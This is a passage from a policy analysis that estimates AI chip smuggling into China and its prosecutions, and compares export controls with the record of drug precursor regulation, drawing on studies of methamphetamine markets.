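Chipmakers have fought the act mainly on technical grounds. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) calls the on-chip mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warns that they would weaken foreign trust in American chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that attackers could exploit the tracking features. The worry about trust has some basis, since Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips in 2025 while Congress was considering the bill. But a timed ping doesn't require a back door or a way to switch the chip off, and it doesn't reveal the data the chip is processing.

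The claim that tracking is infeasible now looks weak. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and a sponsor of the act, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". No written record of this exists, and Nvidia did not comment. But on 30 November it announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits, as Faisal reports. Three days later Jensen Huang, who had said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion, acknowledged to the Senate committee that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

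Nvidia's own tracking software would cover many of the mid-sized buyers that remain after officials exclude the largest companies. However, it relies on the seller to monitor its own customers, and a buyer that plans to resell its chips may never switch the software on. Somebody would then have to visit the buyer and ask where the chips are. If 1% of 20 million lawful chips did not report on a given day, officials would have to account for 200,000 chips, which would take 40 visits even if each building held 5,000. The officers BIS had abroad in 2023 could manage 40 visits, but not 40 new ones every day.

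## How AI chips are diverted from a large lawful market

Most of the AI chips smuggled into China are first sold, apparently lawfully, to a company in another country. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers such as Supermicro, Dell and Gigabyte, which build them into servers for cloud companies, universities and dealers. A server can then change hands several times. On 30 November a Gigabyte spokesman said the company had shipped a server with banned Nvidia chips to Malaysia before it turned up in Shanghai, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). If that is right, the diversion happened after Gigabyte's sale, and Gigabyte's paperwork may have been in order.

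### What a large market offers smugglers

An order for a few hundred chips attracts little attention in a market that has absorbed the equivalent of 22 million H100s. According to Epoch AI, *The New York Times* spoke in 2024 to one vendor in China whose customers ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time and to another who described an order for 2,000. Two thousand H100s are about 0.01% of the world's stock. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit group that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Their average value was about $270,000, roughly the price of one high-end server. No supplier could identify such buyers by the size of their orders, whereas highly enriched uranium (HEU) has so few civilian customers that any new one would be conspicuous.

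There are also many sellers. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counted 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stock figures some sellers gave implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Because smugglers pay for the chips, the original seller has no missing stock or unpaid bill to report.

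Diverting a small share of the lawful supply greatly increases what forbidden buyers have. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips make up 3% of the world's stock but about a third of China's. Each 1% of the world's stock that is diverted to China adds about 18% to what it has from lawful imports and its own factories. The chips in the Supermicro case come to around 141,000 H100-equivalents, which is 0.6% of the world's stock but 12% of what China had obtained without smuggling.

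### How Epoch AI made its estimate

Every smuggled chip has to leave lawful trade and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI made two estimates of the total, one from evidence of diversion and one from evidence of resale.

To estimate diversion, Epoch AI listed 12 cases from indictments and press investigations, totaling about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The cases involving Supermicro and Megaspeed, a Singapore company whose chips the US government is investigating, account for nearly 90% of that total. Epoch AI then discounted the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may not have reached China. It counted between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case, and between none and all of the 50,000 chips that Megaspeed seems to be missing, then subtracted about another fifth for reporting errors. Finally, it divided the result by the share of smuggling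 that journalists and officials have found, for which its median guess is 25%.

In a rough version of this calculation, midpoint values for the two big cases lower the total to about 190,000, and the discount for errors lowers it to about 150,000. The true total is then about 600,000 if investigators have found 25% of the smuggling, 1.5 million if they have found 10%, and 190,000 if they have found 80%. Epoch AI's simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for each uncertain number, gives a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the width of that interval comes from uncertainty about the detection rate.

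Nobody has measured what share of chip smuggling is detected. Figures for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%) influenced Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI argues that investigators should detect a larger share of chip smuggling than of some other illicit trade, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. The argument is reasonable, but it still relies on analogy. Epoch AI gives the top of its range as 80% in one place and 60% in another. Using 60% would raise the low end of the rough calculation to 250,000.

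To estimate smuggling from resale, Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells. Its 90% range for 2024 is 38 to 150 vendors, and it assumed that each sells about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. For example, 75 vendors selling 2,000 chips each would sell 150,000 in total. Some Chinese companies probably arrange their own smuggling without a vendor. Epoch AI's median assumption is that 82% of smuggled chips go through vendors and brokers, which would raise the example total to about 183,000. This method gives an estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

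Epoch AI combined the two results by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on diversion because indictments give specific quantities. The combined median, 660,000, is still nearer the resale figure, because both distributions include occasional very high values, and averaging one of those with an ordinary value gives a high number. Averaging also narrows the interval, because the two methods rarely produce extreme results in the same draw. The narrower interval is justified only if the two methods' errors are largely unrelated. Because the methods share some cases and news reports, the true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider.

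### Other estimates

CNAS estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The intermediaries it modelled were shell companies that buy modest quantities from resellers and cloud companies that buy in bulk and re-export some of the chips. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, used the CNAS figure for 2024 and added its own estimate for 2025.

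| Estimate | Period | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 312,000 H100-equivalents | 176,000–565,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 193,500–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI, diversion only | Through 2025 | 530,000 H100-equivalents | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, resale only | Through 2025 | 700,000 H100-equivalents | 230,000–2.3 million |
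| Epoch AI, combined | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000–1.6 million |

The estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took much of its resale method from CNAS. The estimates are also sensitive to single cases. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was 240,000 until prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges, which raised it by 30%, and another indictment of that size could change all of the estimates.

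Customs records provide a check independent of what reporters and prosecutors find. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers have good reason to mislead Malaysian customs but much less reason to mislead Chinese customs, because selling the chips inside China is legal.

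At the prices in Epoch AI's list of cases, $3.2 billion would buy roughly 130,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents, or a fifth to a quarter of the central estimate, from one transit country. However, some of these chips may already be in the Supermicro or Megaspeed figures, so adding them to the total could count them twice. Trade records also disagree for innocent reasons, since two customs agencies can classify the same machine differently, or one may record where it was made and the other where it was last loaded. The gap is good evidence that a lot of hardware took this route, but it can't establish how much of that hardware was banned chips.

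Under American pressure, Malaysia introduced a rule in 2025 that requires a permit to export or transship AI chips of American origin. Its customs officers seized 72 servers worth about 13 million US dollars at Kuala Lumpur airport in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), which gives the value in Singapore dollars. In October they intercepted a shipment worth $12.2 million, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Together the two shipments were worth less than 1% of the gap in the 2024–25 trade records, so smuggling is evidently much easier to detect afterwards than to stop in transit.

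### The prosecutions

The Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 people charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. Most of the public information about the largest cases still consists of allegations.

In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro, including its co-founder Wally Liaw, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers. Prosecutors say the defendants arranged sales to a company in Southeast Asia that could not have used so many machines, and that most of the servers went on to China. The only amount prosecutors specify as reaching China is $510 million, in April and May 2025, so Epoch AI counted as little as half of the $2.5 billion.

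One defendant, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant is at large, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Neither Supermicro nor Nvidia is a defendant. Prosecutors also allege that members of the scheme deceived inspectors from Supermicro and the Commerce Department. If they did, a visit that finds the expected number of servers is weaker evidence against diversion than it seems.

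| Case | Amount | Intermediary | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro, New York | $2.5 billion sold, at least $510 million allegedly sent to China | Server-company staff, a buyer in Southeast Asia and brokers | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one defendant at large |
| Earthmade Computer, Los Angeles | More than $300 million | Small technology company | Owner indicted and arrested |
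| Hao Global, Houston | $160 million exported or attempted | Shell company | Plea deal |
| Janford Realtor, Tampa | 400 A100 chips, $3.9 million in payments | Company posing as an estate agent | Charges filed |
| Singapore | $390 million of servers | Three individuals | Charged with fraud |
| Keelung, Taiwan | 130 servers, 74 of which allegedly reached China | Nine individuals | Indicted |

The amounts for Houston and Tampa come from *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026). Headline amounts like these measure different things and can exaggerate what China received. The Houston total includes chips that the defendants tried and failed to export. Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI counts only 1,776 H100s from that case as having arrived. At $25,000 to $40,000 each, they would be worth $44 million to $71 million.

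The Earthmade case became public after Epoch AI made its estimate. The Department of Justice announced the arrest on 1 October in *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling of US$300 million* (2026) dates the alleged sales to 2023 and 2024. At $25,000 a chip, $300 million would buy 12,000 H100s, enough to make the case the third largest on Epoch AI's list. Despite its size, the case stayed out of public view for about two years, which supports the assumption that much smuggling has not yet surfaced.

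### Megaspeed

Megaspeed rents out computing power, as do many other Nvidia customers. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, it imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 processors. But Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI. The difference is about 50,000 processors, more than a third of those imported.

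The missing chips may not be in China. Some could be in storage, at sites that Nvidia didn't visit, or with other lawful buyers, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none were diverted. C4ADS concluded that Megaspeed's owners may have ties to China, which raises suspicion but doesn't show that any chips were shipped there.

The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, after its own monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to the company. That month BIS agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, and the Department of Justice then took over the criminal side of the case. No charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported by 11 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request*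 (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have since asked for records on whether anyone halted the inquiry.

If the allegations are true, Megaspeed diverted chips while also running a real business with tens of thousands of chips in place. Such a company is much harder to spot than a shell company with no office, and it can go unnoticed only in a market with many large cloud companies.

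### The resale premium

Under a ban, Chinese buyers compete for the few chips that get through and bid up the price. Tightening the ban cuts the supply further and may also push buyers who had been using lawful chips into the black market. Both effects raise the resale price, which makes smuggling more profitable and draws more people into it. The extra smuggling then offsets part of the cut in supply.

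Suppose a smuggler sells chips for *m* times what they cost and loses a share *q* of them to seizures. Leaving aside other expenses and the risk of prison, the smuggler breaks even when

(1 − *q*) × *m* = 1, or *q* = 1 − 1/*m*.

Smuggled chips usually resell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so a smuggler can lose between a third and a half of them and still break even. Individual deals can fall outside that range. One broker on Epoch AI's list sold about $50 million of chips for $103 million and could have lost 51% of them, while another sold $180 million of chips for $230 million and could have lost only 22%. CNAS estimated that smugglers probably made $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, compared with $55 million a year for BIS's export enforcement.

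More seizures don't necessarily end smuggling, because they make the remaining chips scarcer and raise the premium smugglers can charge. The premium can keep rising until buyers give up or find a substitute. Chinese-made chips limit the premium, as does renting computing power abroad, which is a separate and often lawful channel. Licensing more sales would also lower the premium, but it would supply the same buyers the ban is meant to keep from getting chips. A fall in smuggling after the rules loosen therefore doesn't show that the control is working better.

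The 2025 restriction on Nvidia's H20 is the best available test of the price mechanism. While it was in force, from April to July, smugglers sold more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips in China, according to the *Financial Times*. Epoch AI estimates that this was around 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100-equivalents. One dealer reportedly sold almost $400 million of these chips. Black-market demand seemed to fall when the US lifted the restriction.

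This fits the theory but doesn't prove it. The most popular smuggled chip was the B200, which the United States had never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. Nvidia was shipping the B200 in large numbers for the first time, so smuggling might have grown that spring even without the H20 restriction. There is also no earlier quarterly figure to compare with the *Financial Times* figure. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling for all of 2025 is about 480,000 H100-equivalents, or 120,000 a quarter on average, so $1 billion of sales may have been well below the usual level.

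Lawful buyers of H20s also paid more than three times as much as buyers of smuggled chips for the same raw computing power, because the H20's processor is deliberately slow. Chinese buyers had spent almost $18 billion on H20s with the computing power of about 220,000 H100s, or $82,000 per H100-equivalent. Smuggled chips cost about $23,000 per H100-equivalent at black-market prices. This comparison overstates the advantage of smuggled chips, because the H20 has unusually fast memory and is good at running already trained models. Even so, Chinese developers who wanted to train models had a strong reason to buy smuggled chips before the restriction began.

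By the same figures, smuggling could make up for part of the computing power lost to the ban. Nvidia expected to lose $8 billion of H20 sales in one quarter, which would have supplied about 98,000 H100-equivalents at the earlier prices. The smuggled chips that the *Financial Times* found were worth an eighth as much but had almost half as much computing power.

### How much leakage counts as failure

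CNAS judged in 2025 that enough chips were probably being smuggled to significantly undermine American controls. ChinaTalk found that China had probably imported about as much computing power illegally as legally. At the upper end of Epoch AI's estimated range, smugglers would have supplied more than half of the computing power in China.

These comparisons exaggerate the controls' failure, because China's stock is small partly due to the controls themselves. If a ban kept out every chip but one and China made none of its own, smuggling would account for 100% of its supply. It is more useful to compare the smuggled chips with what China would have bought without the controls.

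Nobody knows how many chips Chinese buyers would have wanted and could not lawfully import, but China's former 26% share of Nvidia's revenue gives a rough estimate. The same share of the world's current stock would be about 5.7 million H100-equivalents. Lawful imports supplied roughly 460,000, according to ChinaTalk, which leaves about 5.3 million. Smugglers delivered about an eighth of those 5.3 million by Epoch AI's central estimate, and less than a third at the top of its interval. If illicit demand is measured this way, the demand ratio for chips is about 4 to 1, not 30 to 1.

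Chinese buyers also found substitutes. ChinaTalk estimates that they had about 900,000 H100-equivalents of domestic chips and rented about another million abroad. Lawful imports and smuggling bring the total to 2.8 million, about half of what the old market share would imply. But American companies have greatly increased their spending since 2022, and Chinese companies might not have kept up even without the controls. If they would have bought only 15% of the world's stock, or 3.3 million H100-equivalents, they now have access to about 85% of that, and the controls have reduced their supply much less than the old market share suggests.

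The controls have more clearly raised Chinese buyers' costs than denied them access to chips. At the prices in Epoch AI's cases, the smuggled chips would have cost very roughly $12 billion from the manufacturer, so a mark-up of 50% to 100% would have added $6 billion to $12 billion. ChinaTalk adds that Nvidia would not service smuggled chips, which may make them harder to use in large clusters. Buyers also can't easily assemble 50,000 identical processors in one building from orders of 300.

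Epoch AI notes that 660,000 H100-equivalents is comparable to what xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the end of 2025. Leakage on this scale probably defeats the control if the aim was to prevent any Chinese company from training a powerful model, but the control seems to be partly working if the aim was to keep China well behind. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 10% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to China, including chips China made itself, compared with 72% to the United States.

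Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by about two thirds between 2024 and 2025, from 169,000 to 280,000, while their computing power tripled because smugglers moved to newer models. Investigators have since broken up several large operations, which may have slowed the flow, but others can still profit from the resale premium by replacing them.

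## What precursor controls did to drug markets

Drug precursors provide the best measurements of what happens when governments restrict a good with many lawful buyers. Police buy drugs undercover and test them, hospitals record what their patients have taken, and governments have introduced dozens of precursor rules on known dates. Epoch AI can estimate how many AI chips reached China, but nobody has measured what chip controls did to Chinese AI.

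### How the 1988 convention works

The 1988 convention binds 191 states and the European Union. By December 2024 its list of controlled chemicals had grown to 51, according to the INCB's *Precursors, Chemicals and Equipment Frequently Used in the Illicit Manufacture* (2025). Each government has to monitor its own manufacturers and traders, watch cross-border trade, and report its seizures to the INCB every year, but only 81 governments sent their 2023 figures by the deadline.

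The most useful tool is the pre-export notice, which 122 governments require. The exporting government must tell them what is being shipped, how much of it, and which companies are buying and selling. If the importing government finds that the buyer has no permit, it can object before the goods leave. Since 2006 governments have exchanged these notices through an online system run by the INCB. Mishra's *UN drug alert stops shipment that could have made 1.6 billion* reports that more than 190 countries and territories used the system in 2025 to monitor over 34,000 planned shipments. INCB's *Precursor and chemical trends in illicit drug manufacturing* (2025) puts the volume of the liquids alone at about 5 billion litres in 2024.

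In the year to November 2024, importing governments objected to 8% of the notices, or about 2,750 shipments. Most objections concerned paperwork, and most of the shipments went ahead later, so an objection usually delays lawful trade rather than stopping a crime.

Governments also estimate their countries' lawful need for four precursors of stimulant drugs, including ephedrine and pseudoephedrine. An exporting government can compare a large order with the importing country's estimate and ask questions. By November 2024, 185 governments had supplied at least one estimate, though more than 45 had left some estimates unchanged for over ten years.

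These estimates can count illicit demand as lawful. Romania's stated need for raw ephedrine rose from 1 tonne in 2021 to more than 8 tonnes in 2022. In 2023 police in four countries broke up a group that had made at least 4.7 tonnes of methamphetamine using medicines from a Romanian company. Romania then cut its estimate to zero. For a year or two, a demand ratio calculated from the official figures would have counted some of the traffickers' purchases as lawful.

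A notice also helps only if the reply is reliable. In January 2024 France gave notice of 500 kg of ephedrine and 500 kg of pseudoephedrine bound for Libya. Neither the exporter nor the importer seemed to have traded in these chemicals before, and Libya had no lawful need for either chemical in raw form. French officials let the shipment go after receiving an email, supposedly from Libya's health ministry, that vouched for the order. The Libyan authorities found that the import permit was forged and objected within the deadline, but the shipment had already been released. It never reached Libya, and there is no record that it left the EU.

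### Low diversion and plentiful drugs

The notices seem to have made international trade a poor source for traffickers. In March 2025 the system stopped 3 tonnes of a fentanyl precursor, enough for 1.4 to 3.3 tonnes of the drug, three months after governments added that chemical to the list. INCB reports few attempts to divert acetic anhydride from international trade, and says diversion of the main lawfully traded precursors of amphetamine and ecstasy is rare. Ephedrine and pseudoephedrine are the exceptions, with possible diversions every year.

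Traffickers turn instead to domestic trade, which the notices do not cover. Colombia, Peru and Bolivia together receive less than 1% of the world's imports of potassium permanganate, which is used to make cocaine, yet Colombia alone seized 139 tonnes of it in 2023. Most of what police seize comes from the country where they find it.

When a chemical's lawful market is very large, a domestic theft can be a tiny share of it and still be enough to make a large quantity of drugs. In August 2024 thieves in the Netherlands took 27,000 litres of acetic anhydride, and police later recovered 15,000. The missing 12,000 litres were about 0.0015% of the 800 million litres that exporters gave notice of that year, but by the Board's lowest estimate they would have been enough to turn Afghanistan's entire 2023 opium harvest into heroin. Nobody has tied the theft to a particular drug.

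*International cooperation through the drug control conventions has helped people* (UN Information Service, 2026) calls the diversion of lawfully produced controlled substances "very low" and credits a system of estimates for this. But that system covers finished medicines such as morphine, which traffickers rarely need when they can make their own drugs. The same press release describes record methamphetamine seizures in East and South-East Asia, a growing cocaine market and expanding manufacture of synthetic drugs in Europe. Overdoses from synthetic drugs fell by 27% in the United States and 17% in Canada, but the International Narcotics Control Board thought it too early to call that a trend.

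The supply of drugs can therefore grow even when few precursors are diverted from lawful trade. To find out whether precursor controls reduce that supply, researchers have to study the drug markets themselves.

### The methamphetamine shortage of 1995

The clearest case began in May 1995, when the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) shut down two companies that had supplied more than half of the precursors used by American methamphetamine makers. In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) tracked prices and purity through the DEA's records of drugs its agents had bought, and the effects on users through Californian records of hospital stays, treatment and arrests.

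| Measure | Largest change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to the old level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Near the old level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Down 50% | Near the old level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Down 35% | Near the old level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Down 50% | Near the old level within 18 months |

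Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell by 55%, but Dobkin and Nicosia found no substantial fall in property or violent crime during the shortage.

This is about as large an effect as any drug policy has achieved, even though millions of people lawfully took the same chemicals for colds. The size of that lawful market hardly mattered because the diversion was so concentrated that DEA agents had to find two companies rather than pick out a few bad sales among millions of good ones.

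The benefit was brief, however. Suppose that admissions fell by half at once and then climbed back in a straight line over 18 months. Hospitals would have avoided a quarter of their admissions over that period, or four and a half months' worth at the earlier rate. That would justify two investigations, but it would be a small benefit from a rule that burdened every buyer of cold medicine for the next twenty years.

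It is also uncertain how much of the fall in admissions the closures caused. A federal rule on tablets containing only ephedrine took effect in August 1995, three months after the closures, and other researchers have credited that rule with much the same fall. Both may have contributed, and their effects are hard to separate in monthly figures because they came so close together.

### Cunningham's studies and their critics

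Most of the evidence that precursor rules work comes from twelve studies by James K. Cunningham and his colleagues. The studies cover 26 interventions in the United States, Canada and Mexico, and Giommoni (2024) reviews them all in *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets*. Cunningham's team takes a monthly series, such as hospital admissions, models its trend and seasonal pattern, and tests whether its average level shifted when a rule took effect. Ten of the studies also follow a comparison series that the rule should not have affected. Across the twelve studies, the team links precursor rules to higher drug prices, lower drug purity and fewer people in hospital or treatment.

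In the earliest study, Cunningham and Liu (2003) examined hospital admissions for methamphetamine in three western states. Admissions fell by 35% in California after the 1989 rule, by 48% to 71% across the three states after the 1995 rule, and by 38% to 61% after the 1997 rule. A fourth rule had no effect.

Reuter and Caulkins (2003), in *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*, welcomed the study but checked it against other evidence. That evidence supported the 1995 fall fairly well. Fewer arrestees tested positive in the five cities with the most methamphetamine use, and national treatment admissions dropped from 48,000 to 41,000. The evidence for the 1997 fall looked weaker. Positive tests declined in only one of the five cities, treatment admissions did not decline, and the price rose by barely 10% for a single quarter.

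The effect of the precursor rule in 1989 is hard to isolate because the Colombian and American governments had just begun a crackdown on cocaine. Emergency-room cases involving other drugs fell by 25% nationally, while methamphetamine cases fell by 40%. If whatever reduced the other cases reduced methamphetamine cases by the same proportion, it would have cut them from 100 to 75, and the precursor rule would account only for the further fall from 75 to 60, which is 20%.

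The price series that Reuter and Caulkins used shows no increase in 1995, when Dobkin and Nicosia found that the price tripled. Quarterly averages can easily blur a four-month spike, but a tripling should still be visible. Of the 1995 findings, the price increase is probably the least reliable and the fall in admissions the most reliable, because several independent records show that fall.

Reuter and Caulkins also objected that the 2003 study measured success by how far admissions fell, although the effect had almost vanished within 6 to 24 months. A cost-benefit comparison depends on the total number of admissions avoided, and the burden on companies and patients may continue long after the benefit has gone. In April 2024, New Zealand lifted part of this burden by letting pharmacists sell pseudoephedrine without a prescription again, though they must record each buyer's name and address.

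One of Cunningham's results directly challenges the idea that a high demand ratio defeats a control. His team found that heroin purity in the United States fell by 40% after the American rules of November 1989, which covered acetic anhydride and the methamphetamine precursors. If the idea were right, the rule on acetic anhydride should have achieved very little, because the chemical's demand ratio is in the thousands. But this was one of the two studies without a comparison series, and it covers the months of the cocaine crackdown, when emergency-room cases involving heroin also fell. It is also the only heroin study good enough for the latest systematic review, and the result would need support from at least one more like it to carry much weight.

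Giommoni raises broader doubts about the twelve studies. Similar rules sometimes had very different effects, the team was sometimes too quick to assume when a rule would start to affect the market, and it did not always consider other causes of a sudden change. He still considers the work among the most substantial in the field and thinks other researchers have unduly ignored it.

### State limits on cold medicine

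Between 2004 and 2006, 35 American states restricted sales of cold medicines containing ephedrine or pseudoephedrine. Shops had to keep the products behind a counter or in a locked cabinet and limit how much each customer bought, and most states also required identification. Because the states acted at different times, *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) compares changes in states that had just adopted limits with changes over the same months in states that had not. A nationwide event such as the cocaine crackdown would affect both groups, so it is much less likely to distort the result.

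The limits reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36%. Most of those that disappeared were small, so domestic output fell by less, about 25%. Fewer laboratories meant less toxic waste, which benefited the neighbours. But the price of methamphetamine did not rise, arrests did not change, and drug tests at workplaces and hospitals showed no significant change in how many people were taking it.

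Dobkin and colleagues conclude that users bought methamphetamine made elsewhere, and they note that imports from Mexico grew at around the same time. The state limits blocked a quarter of domestic output, yet for drug use the *b* of the break-even formula was close to zero. (The workplace tests end in April 2006, so for the last states to act they cover only a few months. The hospital tests run to the end of 2007 and give the same answer.)

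The 1995 closures and the later state limits affected the same precursors, so the size of the lawful market can't explain why only the closures caused a shortage. In 1995 the DEA removed a large part of the national supply at once, which took time to replace. The states removed a smaller part over two years, mostly from small producers, when a foreign industry was already able to expand.

### The 2025 review

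Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), in *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?*, searched thirteen databases and found 26 studies that met their standards. The studies cover 37 interventions, 14 of which were effective. The largest effects were a doubling of prices, a 40% drop in purity and a 43% drop in the share of people who had used a drug in the past month. Effects lasted from a few months to seven years.

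Failures had three causes. Some rules covered chemicals that producers were not using, some mainly affected small-scale producers, and some failed because suppliers found new sources or routes. None of these causes directly involves the volume of lawful trade. For example, a rule that covered the wrong chemical would fail at any demand ratio.

Fourteen successes in 37 attempts is a respectable record for drug enforcement, but it doesn't mean the next rule has a 38% chance of working. Twenty of the studies are American and 23 concern methamphetamine. Cunningham's group probably produced a good share of the studies, so any weakness in its method would affect much of the evidence. The reviewers also saw a high risk in seven studies that unrelated events had influenced the result.

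Controls can change who supplies a market even when they don't shrink it. Many people in the Czech Republic had long made methamphetamine in small quantities when the country tightened pharmacy sales of the tablets they used. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* finds no clear reduction in poisonings afterwards, but more organised crime in the trade. Home producers who relied on local pharmacies had to stop, and gangs that could import tablets in bulk gained customers.

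### Did the recoveries depend on lawful buyers?

Drug markets may have recovered because producers moved to products that governments had exempted for the sake of lawful buyers, or because producers could find other chemicals and other countries whatever governments did. Closing the exemptions would burden patients and shops either way, but it could make the gains from controls last only if the exemptions caused the recovery.

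American history from 1989 to 2006 supports the account based on exemptions. Congress closed the exemptions for cold medicine one at a time, under pressure from manufacturers, and left the most popular products until last. Dobkin and colleagues write that each of these federal measures led methamphetamine producers to switch to sources that were still unregulated. The account would also explain why the market recovered so fast after 1995, since pharmacies across the country sold a close substitute.

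The international rules have the same gap. The convention covers ephedrine and pseudoephedrine but not medicines that contain them, and INCB has repeatedly asked governments to treat the medicines like the chemicals themselves. Seizures of pseudoephedrine medicines reached nearly 1.8 tonnes in 2023, more than four times the 2018 figure. After police shut down the Romanian operation, criminals supplying methamphetamine makers in central Europe began smuggling tablets from several countries in Africa, Asia and Europe.

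Mexico almost eliminated lawful demand for both precursors. It limited pseudoephedrine imports to lawful needs in 2005, required prescriptions in 2007, and in July 2008 banned both except for purposes such as research. Yet Mexican groups still make methamphetamine on an industrial scale, and forensic tests of the drug seized in the United States indicate that they now start from different chemicals. The ban probably delayed them and raised their costs, but the absence of lawful buyers did not stop them permanently.

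The fentanyl trade supports the same conclusion. One listed fentanyl precursor had a modest lawful market of about 900 kg in the year to November 2024, and governments reported no notable seizures of it in 2023. Another had lawful trade of two grams, and governments seized more than 580 kg of it. If traffickers got their supplies mainly from lawful trade, seizures would be larger for the first chemical than for the second. INCB suspects that unregistered dealers supply the second.

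That only 18 of the 147 chemicals in incident reports to INCB were listed is weaker evidence of substitution than it seems. The count includes each kind of chemical once regardless of quantity, so a packet of an obscure substance counts as much as a tanker of acetic anhydride. Fourteen of the 147 were cutting agents and similar additives rather than precursors. Governments also use the reporting system partly to warn each other about new chemicals, which increases the share of unlisted ones.

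Seizures by weight are better evidence that producers switched to uncontrolled chemicals. In 2023 governments seized less than 2.5 tonnes of two ecstasy precursors that had been under international control since 2019, and more than 42 tonnes of a close chemical relative that was not yet controlled. Seizures depend on where police look, but a difference of 17 to 1 is hard to explain without such a switch.

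The relative is what regulators call a designer precursor, a chemical invented to get around the list, with no known lawful use outside research. Its demand ratio is practically zero, so an inspector who identifies a large shipment can easily judge it illicit. Finding the shipments is harder, because smugglers label them as something else, including electronics and non-dairy creamer. In 2023 Germany and Hungary each intercepted more than 11 tonnes of the ecstasy precursor in a single load on its way from China to the Netherlands. Customs officers have to search among all freight instead of among lawful sales of one chemical, so a lower demand ratio does not necessarily make the search easier.

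Lawful demand still matters for many of the substitutes. Besides designer precursors, producers need common acids, solvents and other industrial chemicals, and INCB accepts that close monitoring is not feasible for most of them because so many people use them lawfully. In its latest annual report, INCB (2026) says that widely available dual-use precursors have helped criminal groups exploit gaps in the rules. Governments can exchange voluntary notices about unlisted chemicals, and in 2024 they did so for just over 700 shipments totalling more than 136,000 tonnes. China has also warned its companies about individual chemicals without restricting them. Xinhua reports that the latest warning covers tartaric acid, a common food additive, and that Chinese police seized 27.7 tonnes of unlisted precursors between the start of 2025 and May 2026.

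On this evidence, lawful buyers affect how quickly a drug market recovers more than whether it recovers. An exemption gives producers a substitute they can buy the same week. Without an exemption, they have to develop a new method, find a chemical company willing to make something with no lawful use, or leave the business to producers in another country. These options all take longer, and delay has some value. But nobody has compared recovery times across enough cases to say how much longer, and the best-documented recovery, after 1995, also had the most generous exemptions.

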